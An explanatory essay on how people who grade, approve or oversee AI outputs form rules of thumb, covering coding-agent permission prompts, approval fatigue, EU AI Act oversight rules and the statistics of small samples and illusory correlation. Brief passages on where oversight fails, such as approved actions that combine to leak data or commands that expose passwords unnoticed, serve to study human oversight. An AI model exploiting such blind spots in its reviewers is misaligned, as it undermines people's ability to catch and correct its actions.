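# The rules of thumb people invent when reviewing AI outputs

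## Who reviews AI outputs, and what they have to go on

Companies and public bodies that use AI rely on people to check its outputs. Some grade a model's answers while its developer is still training it. Others work with a finished system. For example, a caseworker may see the system's risk category when deciding on an application, or a programmer may let a software agent run a command. A reviewer is anyone who labels, grades, accepts or rejects AI outputs.

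Much of the output that reviewers judge is opaque, meaning it comes without a usable account of how the system produced it. Many reviewers also lack outcome feedback, which would tell them after the decision what the right answer was. They still have to decide, sometimes hundreds of times a day, so they rely on whatever seems to have worked before. The rules of thumb they invent depend a good deal on what they see in their work.

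### Comparing two answers

Chatbot developers collect training data by asking people to read two answers to the same request and pick the better one. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of models that remember earlier conversations, used a typical version of this task. Participants saw a query with two responses side by side and marked which they would rather receive, on a five-point scale from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". They could also add a note. They had to give an overall preference with no guidance on whether a more personalised answer was better, so each participant had to decide that for themselves.

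Reviewers comparing two AI outputs see only the finished texts on screen. The screen doesn't show what the model drew on, what it guessed, or whether a confident sentence has any support.

Decision times vary with the material. *JudgmentBench* (2026) recorded a median of 1.92 minutes per comparison of legal work, against 4.73 minutes when annotators scored the work on a rubric (a list of criteria). In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators took about seven minutes to rank a pair of long answers to deliberately hard queries. Commercial raters can have little time for the checking involved. A Guardian report reprinted in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) describes a rater of Google's AI whose employer cut the time limit per task from 30 minutes to 15. In that time the rater had to read, fact-check and rate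 about 500 words per response, sometimes more. Google replied, according to Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*, that such ratings help measure how well its systems work and do not directly affect its models. On that account the rater was testing a product rather than training one, though the work looks much the same in either case.

Reviewers who compare answers rarely learn whether they chose correctly, and *Users as Annotators* (2025) points out that preference data often has no true label. The best available check is whether reviewers choose consistently. In the memory study, ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, and favoured the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. The sample was small, but the "slightly better" verdicts were so unstable that the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" ones.

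### Deciding a case with a score on the screen

Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, based on data such as age, education and work history. Each category had its own level of support. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, describes the case in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Advisers saw the category and had formal authority to change it, but the way the system presented its results made it hard to tell whether the category suited the person. Advisers also had no clear guidelines on when to override, too much work and too little training. Some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

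EDPS does not report how many minutes the Polish advisers have per case. Content moderators are among the fastest reviewers, with seconds to judge media that an automated system has flagged.

Feedback is poor here for a different reason than in comparison work. An adviser may well hear that a job seeker found a job, but that does not show whether the category was right, because nobody sees how the same person would have fared with more or less support. Child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who see a risk score when deciding which reports to investigate, have the same problem. Radiologists get better feedback, since a biopsy or a later scan can show whether a reading was right, though the result may come months later and may not reach the person who read the image.

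### Approving an agent's actions

An AI agent uses tools to carry out a task in steps. A coding agent, for instance, reads files, edits a program and runs commands on the user's machine, and it stops to ask for permission before some of these steps. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about these requests and surveyed 115 more. Of the respondents who answered the permission questions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. Some looked at only one thing, such as the file named in the request.

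Approval screens can leave out a lot of relevant information. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tested several designs on 80 volunteers. Its "conventional" version omitted the action's arguments (the exact values the agent will use, such as which file or which recipient), the policy that applies, the agent's earlier steps and the likely consequences. The earlier steps matter because an agent may be allowed to read a customer list and to send an email, but doing one after the other can leak the list. Agents that hand work to other agents are even harder to follow. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that "you can't really perceive" what these sub-agents are doing.

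Nobody seems to have published good figures on how long people spend on each approval. One interviewee complained of having to click something every ten seconds, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) mentions dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. Users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign of approval fatigue.

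A wrong approval may never be discovered. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) points out that a command can delete data or expose a password and leave no trace in the finished code. Only 20% of the 203 developers in its survey said they log or audit what their agents do. Developers who reviewed code carefully were about as likely as the others to approve actions without a close look. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action this way, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference well within chance.

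Since August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have sent each action to an automated check instead of a person. Anthropic made this change after its tests found that the check caught more dangerous commands than people did. The agent goes back to asking the user if the check blocks it three times in a row or twenty times in a session, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The requests that reach a person are therefore likely to be fewer and more unusual than before.

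### How comparisons become a trained model

The usual method of training on comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The developer first trains a reward model, a second model that takes a request and an answer and returns a single number, r. The standard assumption is that a reviewer prefers answer A to answer B with probability 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))), so A has a 50% chance of being preferred if the scores are equal and about 73% if it scores one point higher. The developer adjusts the reward model to make the reviewers' actual choices as probable as possible under this formula. Then the chatbot writes answers to new requests, the reward model scores them, and the developer adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for differing too much from the original chatbot. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the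 chatbot directly on the compared pairs.

This calculation uses only the reviewer's choice. A reviewer who checked every claim leaves the same record as one who picked the longer text because it looked thorough, and the trained model can learn either habit. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) object that RLHF treats each choice as expressing a preference the reviewer already held. Behavioural research going back sixty years suggests that people often have no settled opinion, especially on questions of value, and form one on the spot from cues in the context.

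### Cues, heuristics, personal rules and drift

A cue is any feature that a reviewer can see and act on: an answer's length or tone, a citation, a high score, the name of a file. Its validity is how well it predicts whether the output is right or good. A heuristic is a rule of thumb for deciding by a few cues and ignoring the rest. Salerno and colleagues use the word for the way practitioners judge a permission request by its scope, its risk, its fit with the task and their familiarity with the agent, without fully working out what the agent is about to do. This is reasonable, since three quarters of the study's respondents look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, which are the ones most likely to do lasting damage.

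A personal rule is a heuristic that reviewers have worked out alone or with colleagues and that is not in their instructions. One interviewee steps in whenever an agent claims to have done something but does not show the changes. In the survey, 23% said they would never let an agent delete files, while many others would consider it. Some of these people may be repeating an employer's policy, but individuals differ widely. Wu and colleagues asked developers how much autonomy they give agents in eleven activities, from planning to testing. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in the ratings, differences between activities for 2.1%, and neither for the remaining 70%. Personal rules would make ratings vary more between developers than between activities, but so would temperament or experience.

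Drift is a change over time in the standard a reviewer applies, or a growing mismatch between that standard and the system under review. A third of respondents in the Salerno survey said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, which is the first kind of drift. The mismatch can grow even when the reviewer stays the same. For example, someone who learned to spot bad answers by their invented citations will keep trusting answers with real ones, even after a new model starts citing real papers that do not support its claims.

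Three other things can look like a personal rule to an observer. A written guideline is the easiest to tell apart, since anyone can read it and check a verdict against it. But guidelines don't cover every case. "Choose the better answer" doesn't specify how to choose when one answer is more accurate and the other is clearer. Whatever the reviewer settles on is a personal rule, even if they believe they are following instructions.

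Careless reviewers give verdicts that have no stable relation to the output, such as the same rating for everything. Survey researchers and labelling projects have decent tools against this. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), which collected judgments about privacy, annotators read guidelines, worked through one practice example and had to give a written reason for every verdict. A language model flagged vague reasons, and the researchers reviewed annotators with many flags and removed clearly rushed cases. These checks wouldn't catch a diligent reviewer with a bad rule, who takes their time and gives specific reasons. Inconsistent verdicts also don't always average out. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators from their data, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

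Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine because it is a machine. It always favours the system's recommendation, whereas a reviewer's personal rule can favour accepting or rejecting it, and applies only when a particular cue is present. The two are easy to confuse because the usual evidence is reliance, meaning how far a reviewer's decisions follow the system's output. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. Automation bias would explain that figure, but so would an accurate system, a rule such as "override only when the victim has visible injuries", or fear of taking the blame. Narrowing down the explanation requires cases where the machine is known to be wrong. In one experiment that EDPS cites, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions, and their accuracy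 fell significantly where the suggestion was incorrect. This shows that the suggestions misled them, but not whether they deferred to every suggestion or only to those with some reassuring feature.

### What the law asks of human overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include many tools for hiring, credit and policing. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must build and supply these systems so that the people who oversee them can understand their capacities and limits, "remain aware" of automation bias, interpret their output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses.

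The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* doubts that regulators can readily enforce awareness, and argues that focusing on providers neglects design and context as causes of the bias. The Article also concerns systems in use, so it doesn't cover people who compare answers for training. It usually won't cover ordinary coding agents either, because they fall outside the high-risk class.

The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them, partly because, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, the technical standards were late. Under the amended text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that Annex I covers. Systems already on the market before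 those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

The EDPS paper is advisory and disclaims any legal interpretation, but it recommends more than Article 14 requires. Drawing on work by Sterz and colleagues, it sets four conditions for effective oversight: the overseer needs a means to intervene, the relevant information, real authority to override, and intentions that fit the role. It recommends that employers allow enough time, train people on examples of the system's failures, and supply criteria for tasks with no objectively right answer. Article 14 does not require anyone to tell overseers how their decisions turned out. The EDPS paper comes closer by recommending that audit findings feed into operators' training and by citing as a model the airport scanners that insert fictional threats into X-ray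 images and immediately tell screeners whether they caught them.

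## How a handful of cases produces a rule

Reviewers who seldom learn whether they were right still find out occasionally, such as when a customer complains about an answer they approved or a reference they look up turns out not to exist. After a few such cases, many people feel they know what a bad output looks like. Psychologists have studied how people generalize from a few cases since the 1960s, but mostly with coin flips, statistics problems and clinical tests, so their findings apply to AI reviewers only by analogy. Some of the problems with generalizing from so few cases are simply arithmetic, though, and would affect anyone.

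### The law of small numbers

In *Belief in the law of small numbers* (1971), the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman described a questionnaire they gave to audiences at two professional meetings. One question asked respondents to imagine that an experiment on 20 people had confirmed their theory with a statistically significant result, z = 2.23. (The z value is the size of an effect divided by its standard error, the typical size of a chance deviation.) Respondents then estimated the probability that 10 more people, analyzed on their own, would also give a significant result. The median answer was .85. A reasonable answer is about .48, and only 9 of the 84 respondents answered between .40 and .60.

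To see why, suppose the true effect is exactly as large as the one measured in the first experiment. For a given effect, z grows with the square root of the number of people, so half as many people should give a z of about 2.23/√2, or 1.58. The question specified a one-tailed test, which counts only effects in the predicted direction and requires a z of 1.645. The expected z is slightly below that, so the chance of a significant result is slightly below half, at .47. But the first experiment may have overstated or understated the effect. Averaging over all possible effect sizes, treated as equally likely beforehand, gives .48. Anyone who already doubted the theory should estimate a lower chance.

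Tversky and Kahneman argue that people expect a small sample to resemble its source about as closely as a large one would. They jokingly call this belief the "law of small numbers," after the law of large numbers, a theorem that guarantees a close resemblance only for very large samples. In their example, a researcher wants to know which of two toys infants prefer and sees four of the first five infants choose the same one. Many psychologists would feel some confidence in that result, but if infants had no preference, five of them would split at least that unevenly three times in eight. Similarly, if an AI system gets half its answers wrong, a reviewer who has seen five of its answers with bullet points, four of them wrong, has equally weak evidence that bullet points are linked to accuracy.

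Another question was about a doctoral student whose experiment on 40 animals had produced one surprising result. The student repeated the experiment on 20 more animals and found an effect in the same direction, about two thirds as large, but not statistically significant. That is about as good a repeat as anyone could expect from 20 animals, and it should make the original finding more believable. But the most popular advice, given by 30 of the 77 who answered, was to look for an explanation of the difference between the two groups, although chance could easily have produced it.

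Tversky and Kahneman thought that people keep trusting small samples because they find a cause for every surprise and so never see chance at work. For the same reason, they doubted that research experience would correct this trust, though they thought classroom practice at drawing samples might help. Reviewers of AI outputs can explain chance away too. If a rule about bullet points fails on a legal question, a reviewer can easily decide that legal questions are an exception.

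The questionnaire is weak evidence. The paper gives few details of its method, and Syed (2023), in *Should we believe in the “belief in the law of small numbers?”*, knew of no replication. Syed wrote it to approve a plan by Hong and Feldman to ask lay people reworded versions of the questions and vary the sample sizes. The approval came on 19 June 2023, before Hong and Feldman had collected any data, and they do not appear to have published any results since.

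Benjamin, Moore and Rabin (2017) provide better evidence in *Biased Beliefs About Random Samples*. They asked 104 customers of a Pittsburgh food court and 308 Berkeley students about simulated flips of a fair coin, and paid them partly for accuracy, though the stakes were low. After nine heads in a row, participants on average put the chance of another head at between 32% and 38%, depending on the version of the question. The correct answer is 50%. This error is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run in one direction makes the other outcome due. The students made a similar error even when the heads were not consecutive. When they learned that five randomly chosen flips out of a thousand or a million were heads, they put the chance that another random flip was heads at about 40%. The median answer after a streak was still 50%, so the averages reflect the errors of a sizeable minority.

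People who know that a coin is fair, and who expect even a short run of flips to look fair, will expect a streak to end. Reviewers of an unfamiliar AI system don't know its error rate, so the same belief that short runs reflect the underlying odds leads them to assume that the error rate in the few outputs they have seen is the true one. Benjamin and colleagues cite a 1992 study by Griffin and Tversky in which people had to infer a coin's bias from samples and made mistakes that fitted this pattern.

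Benjamin and colleagues also found the opposite error with large samples. A fair coin flipped 1,000 times gives between 451 and 549 heads 99.8% of the time. Participants asked to divide 100% among three ranges gave this one about 40%, and the ranges above and below about 30% each. Part of the error came from the question, since people tend to spread their percentages over whatever ranges they see. With eleven ranges, the figure for the middle one dropped to 19% in Pittsburgh and 34% in Berkeley. To reduce this effect, the researchers also used five ranges that were almost equally likely. Participants gave the two outermost ranges 26% and 27%, when the true figure was 21.5% each, so they still overestimated extreme results, but by much less. For samples of ten flips, their estimates were about right after the same kind of correction.

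If this carries over to reviewing, the same person could trust a rule based on six cases and dismiss an audit of a thousand. Someone who believes a fair coin could easily land heads 600 times in 1,000 has little reason to be persuaded when an audit finds that a cue predicts the better answer 60% of the time.

Researchers still disagree about how robust the gambler's fallacy is. In five experiments with coloured balls, Xiang, Dorst and Gershman (2025) found it clearly when participants named the next colour, but not reliably when they gave probabilities for a truly random sequence. Van den Berg, Doroc and colleagues (2026), in *Replication Report*, reanalysed those experiments and found that participants expected reversals in both kinds of answer, and more strongly after longer streaks. Jin and Peng (2024), in *The Law of Small Numbers in Financial Markets*, modelled investors who are prone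 to the fallacy. Their model accounts for several odd patterns in records of real trades.

### Six cases and twenty features

Small samples contain many misleading patterns because a reviewer can look at so many features of each output. This makes overconfidence in small samples more harmful.

Suppose a reviewer has learned that three outputs are right and three others are wrong. They could notice 20 yes/no features in each output, such as whether it has a list, quotes a figure or opens with a compliment. Each feature is present in half of all outputs, independently of the other features and of whether the output is right, so none of them is a useful cue.

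Suppose a reviewer checks three right outputs and three wrong ones for 20 features, each of which has an independent 50% chance of appearing in any output, right or wrong. The chance that a given feature appears in all three right outputs and none of the wrong ones is (1/2)^6, or 1 in 64. The reverse pattern is just as likely and just as convincing, so the chance that a feature separates the outputs perfectly is 2 in 64, or about 3%. The chance that none of the 20 features does so is (62/64)^20, or about 53%. That leaves a chance of about 47% that at least one worthless feature will separate the right outputs from the wrong ones perfectly.

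With twelve outputs, six right and six wrong, the chance that a single feature sorts them perfectly by luck falls to 2 in 4,096, and the chance that any of the 20 does falls to about 1%. Doubling the number of cases therefore almost eliminates the problem if the reviewer accepts only perfect rules, but few people are that strict. If the reviewer accepts one exception in six, the chance of finding a worthless rule in the first six outputs is over 99%. If the reviewer accepts two exceptions in twelve, it is still about 54%.

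If a second reviewer sees six different outputs from the same system, both reviewers will find a perfect feature about 22% of the time, but they will find the same rule only about 1% of the time. They are just as likely to hold opposite rules about the same feature, where one, for example, trusts answers with lists and the other distrusts them. In a team of 20, about nine people would have a rule that had never failed them, and most of these rules would be different. The differences that Wu and colleagues measured between individual developers could arise partly in this way, even among equally skilled and careful people.

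Real features overlap, since long answers tend to contain more figures and citations, and this reduces the number of independent chances to be fooled. A rare feature is also less likely to split six outputs perfectly. But people can notice far more than 20 things about a page of text. With 100 independent features, the chance that at least one worthless rule will fit all six outputs is 96%.

A rule drawn from six cases can still be right, because some cues are valid. Suppose one of the 20 features is a good cue that matches the truth 90% of the time. It has a 53% chance of a perfect record on six outputs. The 19 worthless features will average 0.59 perfect records between them, so a rule with a perfect record is slightly more likely to be worthless than real. After twelve outputs, the good cue has a perfect record only 28% of the time, but the worthless features average just 0.009 perfect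 records between them, so about 97% of the perfect rules would be real.

### What a clean spot check can show

Some personal rules are about the whole system. For example, a reviewer might check 20 outputs, find nothing wrong and decide that the rest don't need much reading.

If a system gets a share p of its outputs wrong, the chance that 20 random outputs are all correct is (1 − p)^20, which falls to 5% when p is about 14%. A system with a higher error rate would produce 20 correct outputs less than one time in twenty. A reviewer who finds no errors in 20 outputs can therefore rule out error rates above 14% with 95% confidence, but can't rule out lower ones. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of outputs checked, which gives 15% here.

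| Outputs checked, all correct | Highest error rate not ruled out (95% confidence) | Chance that a system with 1% errors looks this clean | Chance that a system with 5% errors looks this clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 82% | 36% |
| 50 | 6% | 61% | 8% |
| 100 | 3% | 37% | 0.6% |
| 300 | 1% | 5% | almost none |

If 1% of outputs contain errors, a batch of 50 will have none about 60% of the time. Someone who approves a hundred outputs a day would still approve about one mistake a day. Ruling out a higher error rate takes about 300 checks with no errors.

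Spot checks also give different people different impressions of the same system, even when they all report honestly what they saw. If 100 reviewers each check 20 outputs from a system with a 1% error rate, about 82 of them will see no errors, 17 will see one, and one or two will see more. Those who saw one error have observed a rate of 5%, five times the true figure, and may distrust the system for months. Those who saw none may conclude that checking is a waste of time.

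These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every error. Someone who catches only half of them can rule out only error rates above about 28% after 20 clean checks. The figures also assume that the checked outputs are a random sample of the ones that matter. People often try a new system on easy requests first, and a clean record on those is weak evidence about the hard ones. A coding agent user who answers dozens of permission requests a day will soon have approved 300 without noticing a problem, but they may not have noticed if a command exposed a password.

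### Patterns that people expect to see

A worthless rule is wrong on half of new cases, so three more cases should reveal at least one error seven times out of eight. That assumes the reviewer learns the truth about those cases and counts them fairly. Experiments on clinical psychologists give good reason to doubt that reviewers count fairly.

In the 1960s many clinicians used the Draw-a-Person test, in which a patient draws human figures and the clinician looks for signs of personality or illness. *Illusory Correlation*, an encyclopedia entry by Watts, Smith and Lilienfeld (2015), describes how Chapman and Chapman (1967) asked clinicians which signs went with which traits. The clinicians largely agreed. For example, 91% said that odd eyes in a drawing indicate a suspicious person, and 82% said that a large or emphasised head indicates intelligence. Many earlier studies had found that these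 signs did not indicate those traits.

The Chapmans then showed students drawings, each paired at random with two statements about the person who had supposedly drawn it, such as that he was suspicious of other people or worried about his manliness. After going through the set, the students reported the same links between features and traits as the clinicians had, including odd eyes for suspiciousness. They couldn't have learned these links from the random pairings, and probably drew on everyday associations, such as the idea that a suspicious person watches others closely.

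Chapman and Chapman repeated the experiment in 1969 with the Rorschach test, in which people say what they see in inkblots. Clinicians used it to diagnose homosexuality, which American psychiatry then classed as a disorder, and most of them named certain answers, such as seeing feminine clothing, as signs of it. Students named the same signs after looking at materials in which the answers had no correlation with homosexuality. The Chapmans called this illusory correlation, a term that covers any case where people report a relationship that is absent, weaker than they say or the reverse of what they say.

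Training doesn't seem to protect people from seeing links that aren't there. Dowling and Graham (1976) took the names of the ten main scales of the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire, and paired them with ten statements about behaviour so that no statement went with one scale more than another. Undergraduates still reported a link for six of the statements, and graduate students who had taken a course on the MMPI reported one for nine. The course may have given them more associations to project onto the data.

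Watts and colleagues trace the error partly to the way people count. Whether a cue predicts errors depends on four numbers: wrong outputs with the cue, right outputs with it, wrong outputs without it and right outputs without it. People pay most attention to the first. Suppose a reviewer knows which of 100 answers are wrong, and 60 of the answers contain a hedge such as "it is possible that". Twelve of the hedged answers are wrong, and so are eight of the 40 plain ones. The error rate is 20% in both groups, so hedging doesn't predict errors. But a reviewer who thinks hedging is a bad sign can recall twelve examples, while the 48 correct hedged answers are easy to forget.

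People also give more weight to recent cases. *Errors/Biases in Clinical Decision Making* (2015), an entry in the same encyclopedia of clinical psychology, gives the example of a clinician whose last five patients with panic disorder all happened to have symptoms of an eating disorder. She would probably overestimate how common the combination is.

But memory can't be the whole explanation. In *Seek and Ye Shall Find*, Ben-Shakhar, Bar-Hillel and colleagues (1996) gave expert clinicians sets of test results to analyse at home, with all the material in front of them. The researchers suggested to half of the clinicians that the patient had borderline personality disorder, and to the other half that the patient had paranoid personality disorder. The clinicians tended to find support in the results for whichever diagnosis had been suggested to them.

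The chance rules in the previous calculation vary from one reviewer to the next because each person saw different cases, but illusory correlations come from associations that many people share, so a whole team can hold the same bad rule. For example, it sounds plausible that a confident answer comes from a system that knows the subject, or that an answer with spelling mistakes also has factual ones. Either cue may be valid for a particular system, but agreement among reviewers is poor evidence for it, just as it was when the clinicians agreed about odd eyes.

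Seeing too many patterns can be useful. Watts and colleagues cite an evolutionary model by Foster and Kokko (2009), in which natural selection favours false beliefs about danger as long as the occasional true one brings a large enough benefit. Similarly, a reviewer might reasonably keep a doubtful warning sign when a missed error would do serious harm and a false alarm would do little. But this only works if reviewers know how much harm their false alarms do, and many never find out that an alarm was false.

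### Why rejected outputs don't correct the rule

People usually make judgments in order to act on them, and the action determines what they find out afterwards. A college sees how the students it admits turn out, but not how the rejected applicants would have done. In *Confidence in Judgment* (1978), Einhorn and Hogarth argued that this helps explain why people stay confident in poor judgment. Rejected cases are never followed up, so the mistakes among them stay hidden.

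For example, a reviewer might accept answers with a citation and reject answers without one. If they see 200 answers, half with a citation, and 80 of the 100 they accept turn out to be right, the rule looks decent. But to judge the rule, they would also need to know how many of the 100 rejected answers were right, and nobody looks at those again.

| Right answers among the 100 rejected | Accepted answers that turn out right | Correct verdicts out of 200 | Correct verdicts if the reviewer had accepted everything |
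|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 80 of 100 | 140 | 120 |
| 80 | 80 of 100 | 100 | 160 |
| 90 | 80 of 100 | 90 | 170 |

If only 40 of the rejected answers were right, the rule is useful. If 80 were right, citations are irrelevant, and the reviewer would have done much better without the rule. If 90 were right, the rule is backwards. The reviewer's experience is the same in all three cases, and reviewing another thousand answers would not change that. Experience can build sound judgment when feedback is prompt and complete, but here it only adds more of the same misleading evidence.

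In Einhorn and Hogarth's model, confidence depends on how often people get good and bad feedback and on how much each instance matters. Someone who reviews a good AI system can therefore become confident in a worthless rule. If 97% of the outputs are right, about 97% of the accepted ones will be right even if the reviewer accepts them by coin toss. Undetected errors make the record look even better. If 80 of 100 accepted answers are right, a reviewer who discovers only half of the errors will believe that 90 are right.

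A reviewer could break out of this by looking again at some of the answers they rejected, but people seldom do so unprompted. *Behavioral Decision Theory* (1981), a later review by Einhorn and Hogarth, cites experiments in which people tended not to look for information that could prove their hypotheses wrong. In many review jobs, they couldn't look anyway. When a programmer blocks an agent's command, for example, it never runs, so nothing shows whether it would have been harmless.

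In some jobs, decisions to dismiss an AI's alert go unchecked. A radiologist who follows an alert and orders a biopsy will get a result, but one who dismisses it may hear nothing unless the patient falls ill. Radiologists therefore learn much more about their false alarms than about the cancers they missed.

One-sided feedback can also shift a reviewer's criterion, meaning how suspicious they must be before they reject an output. Reviewers have a reason to become stricter when an output they approved goes badly wrong, but they have no reason to relax after rejecting a good one, because they never find out. If bad approvals are discovered, reviewers are therefore likely to end up too strict. If bad approvals go unnoticed, as with many of the commands that coding agents run, reviewers have no reason to become stricter, and every quick approval saves time. That may be part of why a third of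 the respondents in the survey by Salerno and colleagues had become less careful about permission requests.

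## Rules for deciding when to trust the system

Reviewers who never learn the right answer can still compare a system's outputs with their own opinions. If the outputs keep matching, it seems natural to trust the system on cases the reviewers are unsure about. The validity of agreement as a cue depends on how good the reviewer's own judgment is.

### Trusting a system that agrees

*Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) reports three experiments that tested whether paid online workers follow this rule. Participants read 22 facts about a real speed date, such as the two people's ages and how attractive one had found the other. They predicted whether the person who gave that rating wanted a second date, saw a model's prediction and then gave a final answer.

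In the first experiment, 301 participants got no information about how well they or the model were doing. They started with 20 dates on which people in a pilot study had felt confident and mostly given the same answer. The model matched this usual answer on 40%, 70% or 100% of the dates, depending on the group, but was always 70% accurate. Participants didn't always give the usual answer themselves, so their actual rates of agreement with the model were 45%, 67% and 90%. Everyone then judged the same ten harder dates, with the same model predictions.

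Participants who had seen more agreement followed the model more on the harder dates, including those where it was wrong. The effect was modest: the share of final answers that matched the model's was about a third of a standard deviation higher in the 100% group than in the 40% group (d = 0.34), and the share of disagreements in which participants switched to the model's answer was about half a standard deviation higher (d = 0.49). Participants also thought the agreeing model was more accurate, competent and reliable.

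The model that always gave the usual answer was wrong on exactly the six dates that most people got wrong. The model that gave the usual answer 40% of the time was right on all six of those dates and wrong on six others. Participants trusted this second model least, although it could have corrected the most mistakes.

The second experiment used the same dates with 466 new participants. The model agreed with the usual answer on either 50% or 80% of the first 20 dates, and participants then learned that its accuracy on them had been either 50% or 80%. They relied more on the model when its accuracy was 80% (d = 0.39 and 0.32 on the two measures), and agreement no longer had a significant overall effect. Seeing one accuracy figure was apparently enough to make participants stop using the rule. Those who saw the 80% figure still rated the model as more competent when it had agreed more often,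 but they did not follow it more. Lu and Yin suggest that people who had often disagreed with a model that turned out to be accurate began to doubt themselves.

In the third experiment, 402 participants again got no accuracy figure, and the researchers varied how confident people were likely to feel when the model agreed or disagreed with them. Disagreement on dates that people felt sure about reduced reliance (d of about 0.28), but only if they had also felt sure about the dates on which the model agreed. This result is less reliable than the others because the groups agreed with the model by different amounts, and Lu and Yin dropped 94 participants to even them out. Selecting people by what they did after random assignment can make the groups differ in other ways.

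*Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms* (Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues, 2022) found less support for the rule. Participants predicted whether criminal defendants would be rearrested within three years. The analysis covered 493 people and excluded another 369 who had failed attention checks. The model matched each participant's first answer on one, five or nine of ten difficult cases. The number of matches had no clear effect on how far participants followed the model later. More matches did make participants more confident in their own predictions, but only when they received no feedback on outcomes. In that condition, confidence was 0.38 points higher on a five-point scale with five matches than with one.

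The two studies' results may differ because of the cases they used. People felt sure about the cases in Lu and Yin's first experiment, but someone who is guessing has little reason to trust a model more for making the same guess. Fogliato and colleagues also told participants that the model's probabilities were well calibrated, which gave them another reason to trust it.

### How much agreement reveals about accuracy

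Agreement can be a valid cue. Pescetelli and Yeung (2019), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, give a formula for questions with two possible answers. Suppose a reviewer is right with probability a, a model is right with probability b, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right, which has probability a·b, or when both are wrong, which has probability (1 − a)(1 − b). So:

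agreement = a·b + (1 − a)(1 − b)

A better model will agree more often with any reviewer who is right more than half the time, but the difference can be tiny. The table compares two models, one right 90% of the time and the other 60%. The last column shows roughly how many cases a reviewer must see from each model before the better one is 95% likely to have the higher agreement rate.

| Reviewer's accuracy | Agreement with the 90% model | Agreement with the 60% model | Cases needed from each model |
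|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82% | 58% | 23 |
| 70% | 66% | 54% | 100 |
| 55% | 54% | 51% | 1,500 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | no number is enough |
| 40% | 42% | 48% | the worse model agrees more |

The gap in agreement equals the gap in accuracy multiplied by 2a − 1, where a is the reviewer's own accuracy. If the reviewer is right 70% of the time, a 30-point gap in accuracy between two models becomes a 12-point gap in agreement. If the reviewer is right 55% of the time, it becomes a three-point gap. The rule therefore works worst for the reviewers who most need a good model. A reviewer who is right more than half the time overall can also be wrong more than half the time on a particular kind of question, such as one with a tempting wrong answer. On those questions, the rule favours the worse model.

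Agreement also makes good models look worse than they are. Even a perfect model agrees with a 70% reviewer only 70% of the time, so a reviewer who treats the agreement rate as the model's accuracy can never discover that the model is better than they are. Reviewers who knew their own accuracy could correct for this by solving the formula for b:

b = (agreement − (1 − a)) / (2a − 1)

But the correction is very sensitive to overconfidence. A reviewer who is right 70% of the time agrees with the 90%-accurate model 66% of the time. If the reviewer believes they are right 90% of the time, the formula puts the model's accuracy at only 70%.

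A more refined version of the rule weighs each disagreement by the reviewer's confidence. If a reviewer is 80% sure of an answer and the model disagrees, there is still a 20% chance that the model is right, so the disagreement shouldn't count as a definite error. Pescetelli and Yeung point out that this lets people recognise a model that is better than they are, because it will agree with them mostly on the answers they feel surest about. In their first experiment, accurate advisers influenced people more than inaccurate ones, even when people weren't told whether their answers were right. The method only works if people are more often right when they feel sure.

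### When reviewer and model make the same mistakes

The formula no longer holds if the reviewer and the model tend to make the same mistakes, because shared mistakes raise agreement without raising accuracy. For example, both might repeat a popular misconception or rely on the same incomplete record.

Pescetelli and Yeung tested how people respond to this in a second experiment. 46 participants judged which of two boxes flashed on a screen had more dots. The difficulty adapted so that each person was right about 70% of the time. Participants then heard a recorded opinion, supposedly from one of four advisers. Two advisers were right about 80% of the time and two about 60%. Within each pair, one adviser agreed with the participant about 80% of the time and the other about 60%.

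If an adviser's mistakes were independent of the participants' mistakes, an adviser with 60% accuracy would agree with these participants 54% of the time, and one with 80% accuracy would agree 62% of the time. The adviser with 60% accuracy and 80% agreement therefore shared many of their mistakes. In ten trials, a participant would on average give seven right answers and three wrong ones, and this adviser would agree with 5.5 of the right answers and 2.5 of the wrong ones. Agreement from this adviser was thus a weak sign that the participant had made a mistake.

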